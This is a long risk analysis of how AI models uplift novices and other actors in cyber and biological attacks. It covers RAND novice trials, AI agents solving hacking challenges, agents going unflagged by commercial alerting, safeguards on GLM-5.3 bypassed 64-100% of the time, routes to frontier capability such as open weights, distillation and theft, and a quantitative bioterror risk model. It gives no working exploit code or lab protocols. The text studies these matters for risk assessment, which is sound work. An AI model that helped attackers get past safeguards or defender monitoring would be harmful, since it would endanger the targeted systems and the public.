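The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to keep going, without improving their work at every later stage. Because of safeguards, the models refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. So the trial measured what novices gain from models that sometimes refuse, which may be less than they would gain from the same models without safeguards.

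RAND then gave the same challenges to newer models running as agents, which act on their own. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that almost all the human participants had failed with up to eight hours to try. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and stepped in only when a process had stopped responding.

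Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. No novices took part in the second study, so this is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The biology novices studied by Zhang and colleagues often did worse with a model than the model did alone, but an agent that tests its own work and continues until it has the flag gives its user far fewer chances to make mistakes. The main doubt is whether a real novice would describe the goal clearly, notice that the agent had stalled, and keep trying.

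The two RAND studies differ in how the AI was used as well as in the age of the models. Participants in the trial did the work themselves using chatbots, while in the other study agents did the work for the researchers. An analyst who relied on the trial alone would have expected little change in the number of capable actors, only months before publicly available tools could complete the same tasks.

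Competition results suggest that AI helps experienced teams more than less-skilled ones. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 958 were human-only and 120 had AI agents, and the AI teams completed significantly more challenges. But Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that the gains went to experienced teams and that less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

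This seems to contradict the hint in RAND's trial that novices gain most, but the competition is weaker evidence than the trial. Teams registered in one category or the other, so those with AI may have differed from the rest in skill or enthusiasm before they started. The data also come from Hack The Box, the company that hosted the event. The finding about weaker teams is still plausible, because running agents across many timed challenges takes some organisation.

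Other work on human users is at an early stage. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* that existing evaluations have mostly tested AI separately from human players. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a student with no hacking experience as they used an agent to attempt challenges from a national competition. A case study of one person can show where a beginner gets stuck, but not how common that is. Researchers have measured human uplift in cyber attacks much less well than model autonomy, and the only randomised trial among these studies used models from 2025.

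### Defenders, alarms and hardened systems

AISI's ranges differ from a well-run company's network in ways that make them easier to attack. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The networks are small, and the attacker starts with access to them. The designers also arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, so there is always a complete route to the goal, which may not be true of a real network. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

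Even modest monitoring could change the results considerably. Suppose a model finishes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching. If each step also had a 2% chance of alerting defenders who then stopped the attack, the model would succeed about 31% of the time. At 5% per step, it would succeed about 12% of the time. Defenders might also close the route after detecting an attack, so the earlier calculation for repeated attempts would no longer apply.

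AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides some evidence about how often alarms go off in practice. It describes a two-week exercise against a copy of AISI's own research platform, with the same monitoring as the real one. The exercise assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. Models found a previously unknown route that combined five steps, which AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed.

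A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced system correctly identified some of the aggressive behaviour as unusual. The exercise shows that AI agents can get past some real monitoring and that better monitoring helps, but it did not include novices or staff trying to stop the attack. Models that only read the source code produced many reports marked "high" or "critical", and it took experienced engineers to work out that many were less serious than claimed or could not be exploited. A beginner would have to do that sorting alone or let an agent try each idea on the live system, which is more likely to attract attention.

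Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results are harder to compare because they depend on how good the defenders are. AI also helps defenders, which a challenge with a passive target doesn't measure.

### Were the claims about Mythos exaggerated?

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber skills, and some security specialists replied that the company was overstating them. Security expert Bruce Schneier called the whole episode a marketing stunt. The disagreement matters because if older public models can do the same work, limiting access to the new one does little to change who can attack.

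Finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit for it are different skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on each. For exploits, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into an index. On this index, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

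Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and caused no catastrophe when it was released to the public. The best-known comparison of this sort is *How good is Mythos?*, a post on the blog Point Estimate. Epoch AI replies that some of the scores came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, and that both models were already close to the maximum on other benchmarks. In the post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a professional penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to test their security) adds that most of those benchmarks measure general hacking or work with known flaws. On ExploitBench, a harder test of writing exploits, Mythos Preview reached the most severe level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. The penetration tester still thinks GPT-5.5 is about as good for most cyber tasks, and cheaper.

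The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the count of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the rise may reflect more searching as well as a better model. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

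The curl result matters, but curl may have had few flaws left to find. It also does much less than a web browser, so there are fewer places where flaws could be. In April, the Firefox team fixed 423 security flaws and credited Mythos Preview with 271 of them. The Firefox result is probably the better guide to how well the model finds flaws in complicated software, and the curl result to how well it finds them in software that other AI tools have already searched.

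The other main sceptical argument comes from AISLE, a company that Schneier advises and that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. It showed that cheaper models could also recognise two flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All eight models it tried identified the simpler flaw, but only one fully identified the subtler one. However, AISLE had given the models the relevant code and hints about what to look for, and it did not test whether they could write a working exploit. When Semgrep, another security company, pointed publicly available models at the right files and told them only to find vulnerabilities, none found either flaw.

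The two experiments are compatible if they represent different actors. AISLE's models had help from people who knew where to look, which suggests that a specialist can do a lot with a cheap model. Semgrep's plain request is closer to what a novice would type, and in that test the cheaper models were not enough. Mythos Preview may therefore add relatively little for an expert who already uses older models well, and considerably more for someone who cannot narrow down the search. Its lower rate of false alarms would also help novices more, because they are less able to recognise a false alarm.

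In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on whether his own explainer for 80,000 Hours had been too alarmist. There is good evidence of a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. Comparing how well different models search the same difficult software with the same budget would settle whether there was also a jump in finding flaws, but nobody has published such a comparison.

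### What a novice could do with such a model

Lack of skill is probably no longer much of a barrier to attacking a poorly maintained system with known flaws. Attackers who could not program used to depend on malicious code written by others, but Sperisen and colleagues observe that an agent can now write and run such code on request. All of their challenges together cost less than $20, well within the $1,000 budget of an amateur in RAND's OC1 category. For breaking into an unpatched system that the attacker can already reach, N should be close to the number of people who have a capable agent that will not refuse and can give it simple instructions.

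The same inference does not extend to breaking into a particular well-defended organisation. AISI's ranges start the attacker inside the network, but a novice would first have to get in and then avoid detection by people paid to look for intruders. An agent might help with both, but no published trial has tested a novice with an agent against active defenders. The tests also do not cover what comes after a break-in, such as making money from the stolen access without being identified.

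A novice who does not care which organisation is the victim has an easier task, because an AI agent can try many targets and the attacker needs only one with weak defences. The number of actors capable of this kind of attack may already have risen a great deal, and how much they can do depends largely on how many systems remain unpatched and unmonitored.

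## Estimating when each group gets the capability

Most tests measure what people can do with a frontier model, or what the model can do alone. An analyst also needs to estimate when each group of actors will be able to use such a model, because it gives them no uplift until then. A group can train an equally good model itself, but using one that somebody else has trained is nearly always quicker. Training costs still matter because they determine how many developers can make such a model, and any of them might release it.

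### Money, compute and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the relation between a developer's spending and the quality of its model into two parts. Money buys compute, the computing operations that go into training, and compute buys performance. If i is the investment in dollars, b the number of operations and p the performance, then

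b = H(i)

p = A(b) = A(H(i))

H depends on hardware and improves as chips do more operations per dollar. A depends on algorithms and improves as researchers find training methods that get more performance out of each operation. Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. Capabilities are the real-world problems a model can solve. They may appear abruptly as performance rises, which makes them harder to predict than performance.

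Because H and A both improve with time, a fixed budget buys more performance each year (the performance effect). For the same reason, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). For example, if training a model to the level a capability requires costs $100 million this year, it will cost less next year, and some developers who could not afford the capability this year will then be able to.

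If the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that costs C today comes within a budget of i after

t = ln(C ÷ i) ÷ ln(g) years

Suppose a capability would cost $3 billion today, and the cost falls threefold a year. A large developer that can spend $1 billion on a model gets the capability after one year, a company that can spend $10 million gets it after 5.2 years, and an individual who can spend $10,000 gets it after 11.5 years. But by the time the company gets it, the large developer can train a model that would have cost $300 billion at the start. Heim and Pilz write in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the large developer may by then have found a second, more dangerous capability. Large developers therefore keep discovering new capabilities first while older ones spread.

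### How fast the cost falls

The waiting time is very sensitive to g, the rate at which the cost falls. The cost of training a capability falls from $100 million to $1 million in 4.2 years if it drops threefold a year, and in 2.6 years if it drops sixfold. The starting cost matters less. If the capability really cost $200 million, the wait at the threefold rate would be only about seven and a half months longer.

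Pilz and colleagues give several examples from which we can calculate a yearly rate. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, adds that algorithms for language models improve fast enough to double effective compute about every eight months. For figures that cover only algorithms, the table also includes hardware improvement, which Pilz and colleagues put at a doubling about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year.

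| Evidence | Yearly fall in cost | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition algorithms, 2012–2019, plus hardware | 2.4 times | 5.2 years |
| Matching GPT-3, 2020–2022 | 3.2 times | 4.0 years |
| Image recognition algorithms, 2012–2022, plus hardware | 3.6 times | 3.6 years |
| Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, 2017–2021 | 3.8 times | 3.5 years |
| Language model algorithms, plus hardware | 4.0 times | 3.3 years |

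None of these estimates is close to sixfold, which would require algorithms alone to improve about 4.2-fold a year. But the estimates are old, and three of the five come from image recognition, which may be a poor guide to models that write exploits or plan experiments. The GPT-3 figure relies on Mosaic's claim that it could match the model for a tenth of the price. Until someone measures the rate for models with the capability in question, an analyst should probably try annual rates from about 2.5-fold to sixfold, which put the wait between two and a half and five years.

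These costs also include only the compute for a successful training run. Pilz and colleagues point out that large-scale training is a hard engineering problem that needs talented researchers. $1 million will therefore be enough to pay for the compute before it is enough to make the model.

### What widens or narrows the lead

The simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same chips and algorithms. But AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Growing budgets lengthen the leaders' advantage by bringing forward the date when they find a capability. They do not delay the date when a small developer can afford it, so a growing lead does not mean that the capability will spread later.

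Secret algorithms delay small developers, who have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows the method or discover it independently. In 2019 OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but it published almost none of this for GPT-4. Some large companies also design their own chips and probably pay less to use them than outsiders do.

Performance ceilings, by contrast, let small developers catch up with the leaders. Software that reads handwritten digits, for example, has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders gain almost nothing by spending more. Small developers can be dangerous even without catching up, because they only need the performance that the harmful task requires.

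Some dangerous capabilities may never need a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but make an exception for specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold. The cost of training a frontier model is a poor guide to who could build one of these tools.

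### Will small developers converge on the leaders?

The MIT brief summarises *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson. The paper compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. At first the growing budget produces a much better model. But each increase in compute removes less error than the one before, and the developer with the fixed budget keeps benefiting from better chips and algorithms, so the gap eventually narrows.

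As a hypothetical example, suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute removes 29% of a model's avoidable error, and that two developers both start with an avoidable error of 1. One has a fixed budget, but better chips and algorithms raise its effective compute fourfold a year. The other's budget is also growing, so its effective compute rises 14.4-fold a year. After three years, the fixed-budget developer's avoidable error is 0.536 and the other's is 0.301, a difference of 0.235. After ten years, the figures are 0.125 and 0.018, and the difference has shrunk to 0.107.

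However, the ratio between the two errors keeps growing. After three years the leader has a little over half the small developer's avoidable error, and after ten years about a seventh. Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on the task. A difference of 0.107 may be hard to notice when a model answers one question. But to finish a 32-step attack even 30% of the time, a model needs over 96% reliability at each step, so a small difference in error could determine whether it finishes.

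Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that their argument is weaker in contests between opponents, where a small advantage can decide the result. They are also unsure whether it holds for models trained on synthetic data, which might learn skills that no human has. They cite data showing rapid convergence among commercial models with fixed running costs, but the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy calls these data "suggestive, but still sparse". An analyst counting capable actors doesn't need to assume convergence, because a small developer that always stays far behind the leaders will still eventually pass every fixed level of performance, as long as its costs keep falling.

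### Using a model that somebody else trained

Few people will ever train a large model, but they can use one that somebody else trained. If a developer spends $100 million training a model and puts it online, somebody with no training budget can use it the same day. The calculation above therefore gives only the latest likely date for each group, and the actual date depends on what developers do with their models.

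The quickest way to get the capability is through the developer's own service, which anyone with an account can use on the day a model launches. The developer can, however, refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. How much this delays harmful users varies widely. Safeguards did little to hinder the novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study, but they blocked requests from half of the people using AI in RAND's cyber trial. Developers may also keep their most capable versions from the general public. In November 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber first to a limited number of customers who test systems by attacking them, and required extra identity and account checks, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Criminals could still get access if they stole a customer's account or were customers themselves.

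Releasing a model's weights openly gives far more people access to it, and the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Irregular also reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. People get a capability this way only after an open-weight developer catches up with the frontier and decides to publish. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks for extra safety testing.

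Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is mainly useful to companies that already have compute and engineers, because they still have to train a model and need a very large number of answers from the one they are copying. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale to build its open-weight Kimi K3. Moonshot had not responded. The article also reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling Claude.

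If the allegations are right, distillation also helps people who could never distil a model themselves, since they can download the result. But it probably explains only part of how fast open-weight models improve. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thinks that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model but is "nothing close to the whole story". Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and its size accounts for many of its gains. Developers need a model's answers to distil it, so restricting access to a frontier model should slow distillation.

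Theft could give an actor a frontier model without safeguards, perhaps before the developer has released it. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The thief has to break into a well-defended company or recruit an insider, and then needs enough hardware to run the model. A state that can do this was probably already a capable actor, so theft is more likely to increase the maximum possible harm than to add many capable actors. That would change if the thief published the model or lost control of it.

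People with money but no skill can pay someone to carry out the attack or run the model. They have to wait until a seller has a suitable model, and then find a seller who won't cheat them or inform on them. AI could make such services much cheaper. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's tests, in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's work, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. A seller running several such jobs at once could serve many customers.

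### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models become available to every group at once, so how far they lag behind closed models is probably the most useful single number for estimating when each group gets a capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this lag by matching each open-weight model with closed models that performed about as well and counting the months between their release dates. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

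AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It bases this on three comparisons. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well in every difficulty band as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

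This range describes only the best open-weight models. In the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for cyber attacks, so its lag behind the frontier on that test was longer than the headline range. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because they come from few tests and do not show why a model stopped, which could be because it lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

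GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the large jump in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the whole network attack by the time of the study. According to thezvi, open models are fewer months behind overall than they were, but more now happens in each month. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those open models can handle.

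Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. A network attack that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other providers may charge more or less. An amateur in RAND's OC1 category, with $1,000 to spend, could afford 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with V4-Pro. Extra runs help little if they all stop at the same step, so it is fairer to compare costs on short tasks that both models being compared always solved. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

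AISI warns against extending its result to other fields. Epoch AI estimates that the overall lag has been about four months since January 2026, which is similar to AISI's figure, but the lag could be much longer in a subject that few customers pay for, such as virology. Estimating the lag in biology would require the same kind of matching on biological tasks.

The lag also depends on the choices of a few companies. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, they could keep pace with the frontier while the public fell further behind each month. One American company could reduce the lag to zero by publishing the weights of its best model.

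### Whether open weights have matched Mythos Preview

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models reached the most severe level of exploit on 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

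Kimi K3 did better in the simulated network, completing 17 of the 32 steps on average and finishing the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its average fits AISI's estimate of the lag, because it is close to the 16 steps completed by Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. The two tests together also show how unevenly an open-weight model can catch up. Kimi K3 was beginning to complete the network attack, as Mythos Preview had first done in April, but it had not begun to match Mythos Preview on severe exploits.

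GLM-5.3 followed in August and closed much of that gap. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it developed complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had always failed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, so an open-weight model had roughly matched it at writing exploits after about four months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, also estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

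Anthropic has a reason to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous, because it competes with Z.ai and has reportedly asked the American government to consider restricting open models built through unauthorised distillation. NIST's estimate makes it less likely that bias explains the result. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* describes tests by Irregular that give a better reason for doubt. When GLM-5.3 searched open-source programs for flaws, about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined relied partly on code the model had reconstructed from memory. It may therefore do worse on unfamiliar software.

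Memorization cannot explain everything, though. Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in part of a web browser and combined them into an exploit. In November, the Israeli security company A Security published a test of seven models on web applications built for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. GLM-5.3 found 86% of the planted flaws in each run and was the only model to find all of them at least once in three runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% per run. The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but no version of Mythos.

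GLM-5.3 appears weaker at carrying out a whole attack than at writing exploits. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, which were not identical, leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12. Open-weight models have roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but there is much less evidence that they have matched it at planning and finishing a long operation.

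### Running the model at home

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but almost nobody can run it on their own computer. Even if each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes up only half a byte, the model needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. The best gaming graphics cards have about 32 gigabytes, so it would take 44 of them just to hold the parameters. Most people who use the largest open-weight models will rent computers or pay a company that hosts them.

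Renting is good enough for somebody who mainly lacks skill, and a long run costs only $46. But it leaves a payment record, and the hosting company could notice what the customer is doing. A person who wants to avoid both has to wait for a smaller model of the same quality. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on a single top gaming card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that still holds, a model as good as Mythos Preview would first run on such a card between October 2026 and April 2027, up to eight months after the release of GLM-5.3.

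That estimate may be too early for cyber attacks. It rests on general benchmarks, most of which require short answers, and small models may do worse on long tasks. A home computer is also slow. At 1,000 tokens a second, a run of 100 million tokens would take 28 hours, and ten attempts would take almost twelve days.

### From having a model to using it

The table lists these delays for a cyber capability that costs $100 million to train, counted from the release of the first closed model with that capability. The 4 to 7 months for open weights on rented computers is AISI's lag for cyber attacks, and the 6 to 12 months for a gaming card is Epoch AI's general estimate. The training figures come from the range of rates above, and the rest are rough judgements.

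| Route | Unskilled individual | Criminal group | Small AI developer | State with a strong cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 5 to 10 years with $10,000, and then only with expert help | 3 to 5 years with $1 million | 3 to 5 years with $1 million | Depends on staff more than money |
| Developer's service | None for requests that it allows | None, until the developer bans the accounts | None for requests that it allows | None, and perhaps early access to a domestic model |
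| Open weights, rented computers | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Open weights, one gaming card | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| Distillation | Not feasible | Unlikely | Several months | Several months |
| Theft | Not feasible | Unlikely without an insider | Unlikely | Possibly before release |
| Hired service | Soon after sellers have a model | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |

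An unskilled individual can download an open-weight model with the capability years before they could afford to train one. Open weights become available to everyone at the same time, so better-funded groups lose most of their head start. The remaining gap comes from differences in how well each group can use the model.

That difference can be large. In the test by A Security, the models worked inside a four-agent system that the company had built, and each run began with a list of 100 leads, so the result depended partly on the company's expertise. The 20 minutes of attention that GLM-5.3-Flash needed also came from experts, researchers who knew which flaws to give it and could recognise a working exploit. A novice with the same model would start with an empty prompt, but a criminal group with one good programmer could build a similar system and share it among its members.

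An exploit is also only part of an attack. Lambert (2026) accepts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 has reached the level of Mythos Preview, but argues that harm requires several conditions to be met at once. He gives the example of an exploit, developed by Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, that could take files from the computer of a Firefox user who visited a particular website. An attacker would still have to set up the site and get the right people to visit it while their browsers remained unpatched.

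The delays in the table therefore give the earliest dates each group could gain the capability, and estimates should also include time to learn to use it. For skilled attackers this may be a few weeks. For novices it depends mostly on whether somebody packages the model as an agent that needs only a plain instruction, as Claude Code did for RAND's challenges. Packaging a model this way costs far less than making one, and one person can do it for everyone else.

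## From capable people to the chance of an attack

Righetti uses a count of capable people to estimate expected deaths from one kind of attack, in which a lone attacker makes a virus and causes an epidemic. He defines a lone attacker as one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. He chose lone attackers partly because few of them could succeed today, so AI could make a bigger difference. The model leaves out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax, so the total risk from biological weapons must be higher than its estimates.

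The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it. Multiplying A, L and O gives N, the number of capable people. R is the attempt rate, E is the chance that an attack by a capable person causes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

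### Three groups of people

Righetti distinguishes people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. To estimate the size of the first group, he starts with the roughly 2,600 people who earn such doctorates in the United States each year. He counts 16 years' worth of them, because older cohorts were smaller and some of their skills are out of date. He assumes that 60% could afford a home laboratory, and that the world has 3.5 times as many such people as the United States. This gives about 87,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after checking other data. Similar calculations give 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million other people.

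Experts disagree much more about L. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could learn from online courses. One published assessment gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance and novices 0% to 5%. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The experts' answers implied about 11% for biologists with doctorates and 1% for STEM graduates. Righetti estimates 20% for the biologists, 1% for the STEM graduates and 0.05% for everyone else.

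These percentages depend on how soon people give up. Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month on such a project, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The median respondent in the survey gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining the two, he finds that people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the graduates' successes. An AI system would therefore add many capable people only if it made success likely within three to six months, before most people stop trying.

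O covers obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, staying unnoticed and releasing the virus. In a database of terrorist plots, 10 of the 48 people who tried to obtain a biological weapon succeeded (21%). But anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more competent than the average plotter, so Righetti uses 65% for biologists with doctorates and 26% for the other two groups.

His summary table labels this row as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". This is backwards, because the chapter on the parameter gives 65%, 26% and 26% as success rates. The summary also rounds the laboratory success rate for "everyone else" from 0.05% to 0.1%, which doubles the number of capable people in that group. Multiplying the chapter's values gives 97,500 capable people, close to the 89,000 he reports. However, his text describes raising the operational success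 rate for novices to 50%, not 26%, which would make the baseline about 170,000.

### The steps that AI could make easier

According to Righetti, an attacker must find a virus that would really spread, do the laboratory work, and carry out the operation without being stopped. He rates the first two steps as hard and the third as medium. Many of the experts he interviewed thought that no single step blocks every attempt and that removing one would not make success certain.

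He sets a threshold of AI help for each step. The threshold for laboratory work is the additional 10% of STEM graduates already described, with a three-month limit. An AI system passes the operational threshold if graduates who use it for two weeks can write attack plans that score 7 out of 9 with judges chosen by the US national security community. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5. For virus discovery, a team of experts must produce a design that most such judges consider comparable to COVID-19.

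The main AI scenario is hypothetical and assumes that a system has passed the laboratory and operational thresholds and that nobody has added safeguards in response. The wet-laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no increase among novices as large as the one assumed here. Where a cell in the table has two figures, the first is the baseline and the second assumes AI help. The last two rows are products of the rows above.

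| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Of those, not stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Capable people** | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| **Expected attempts by capable people per year** | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0003 → 0.010 |

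The third row stays the same even though the scenario includes help with operations. Righetti reasons that AI would improve people's plans, but that newly capable people would be less exceptional than those who could already do the laboratory work. He assumes that these two effects cancel out, which is a guess. If AI helped more than he assumes, both the head count and the risk would be higher.

### From an attempt to an epidemic

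Even a successfully made virus might not spread. Righetti estimates a 40% chance that at least one known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it, and an 80% chance that the outbreak then takes off. Multiplying these gives 16%, which he rounds up to about 20%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 40%. He gave little weight to the answers from experts and superforecasters in the larger survey because they split into two groups on whether a suitable design exists.

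He estimates deaths from the record of natural pandemics, using an average of about 2.5 million with an interval of 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on rare disasters. Most of the sources he compares imply 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but only 400,000 to 1.1 million if he excludes events that kill more than 100 million people.

He then ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each quantity at random from its range. Eleven reviewers (six subject specialists and five superforecasters) also made estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals for the model's estimates and median lower and upper limits for the reviewers' estimates.

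| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people, model | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Epidemic per year, model | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, model | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

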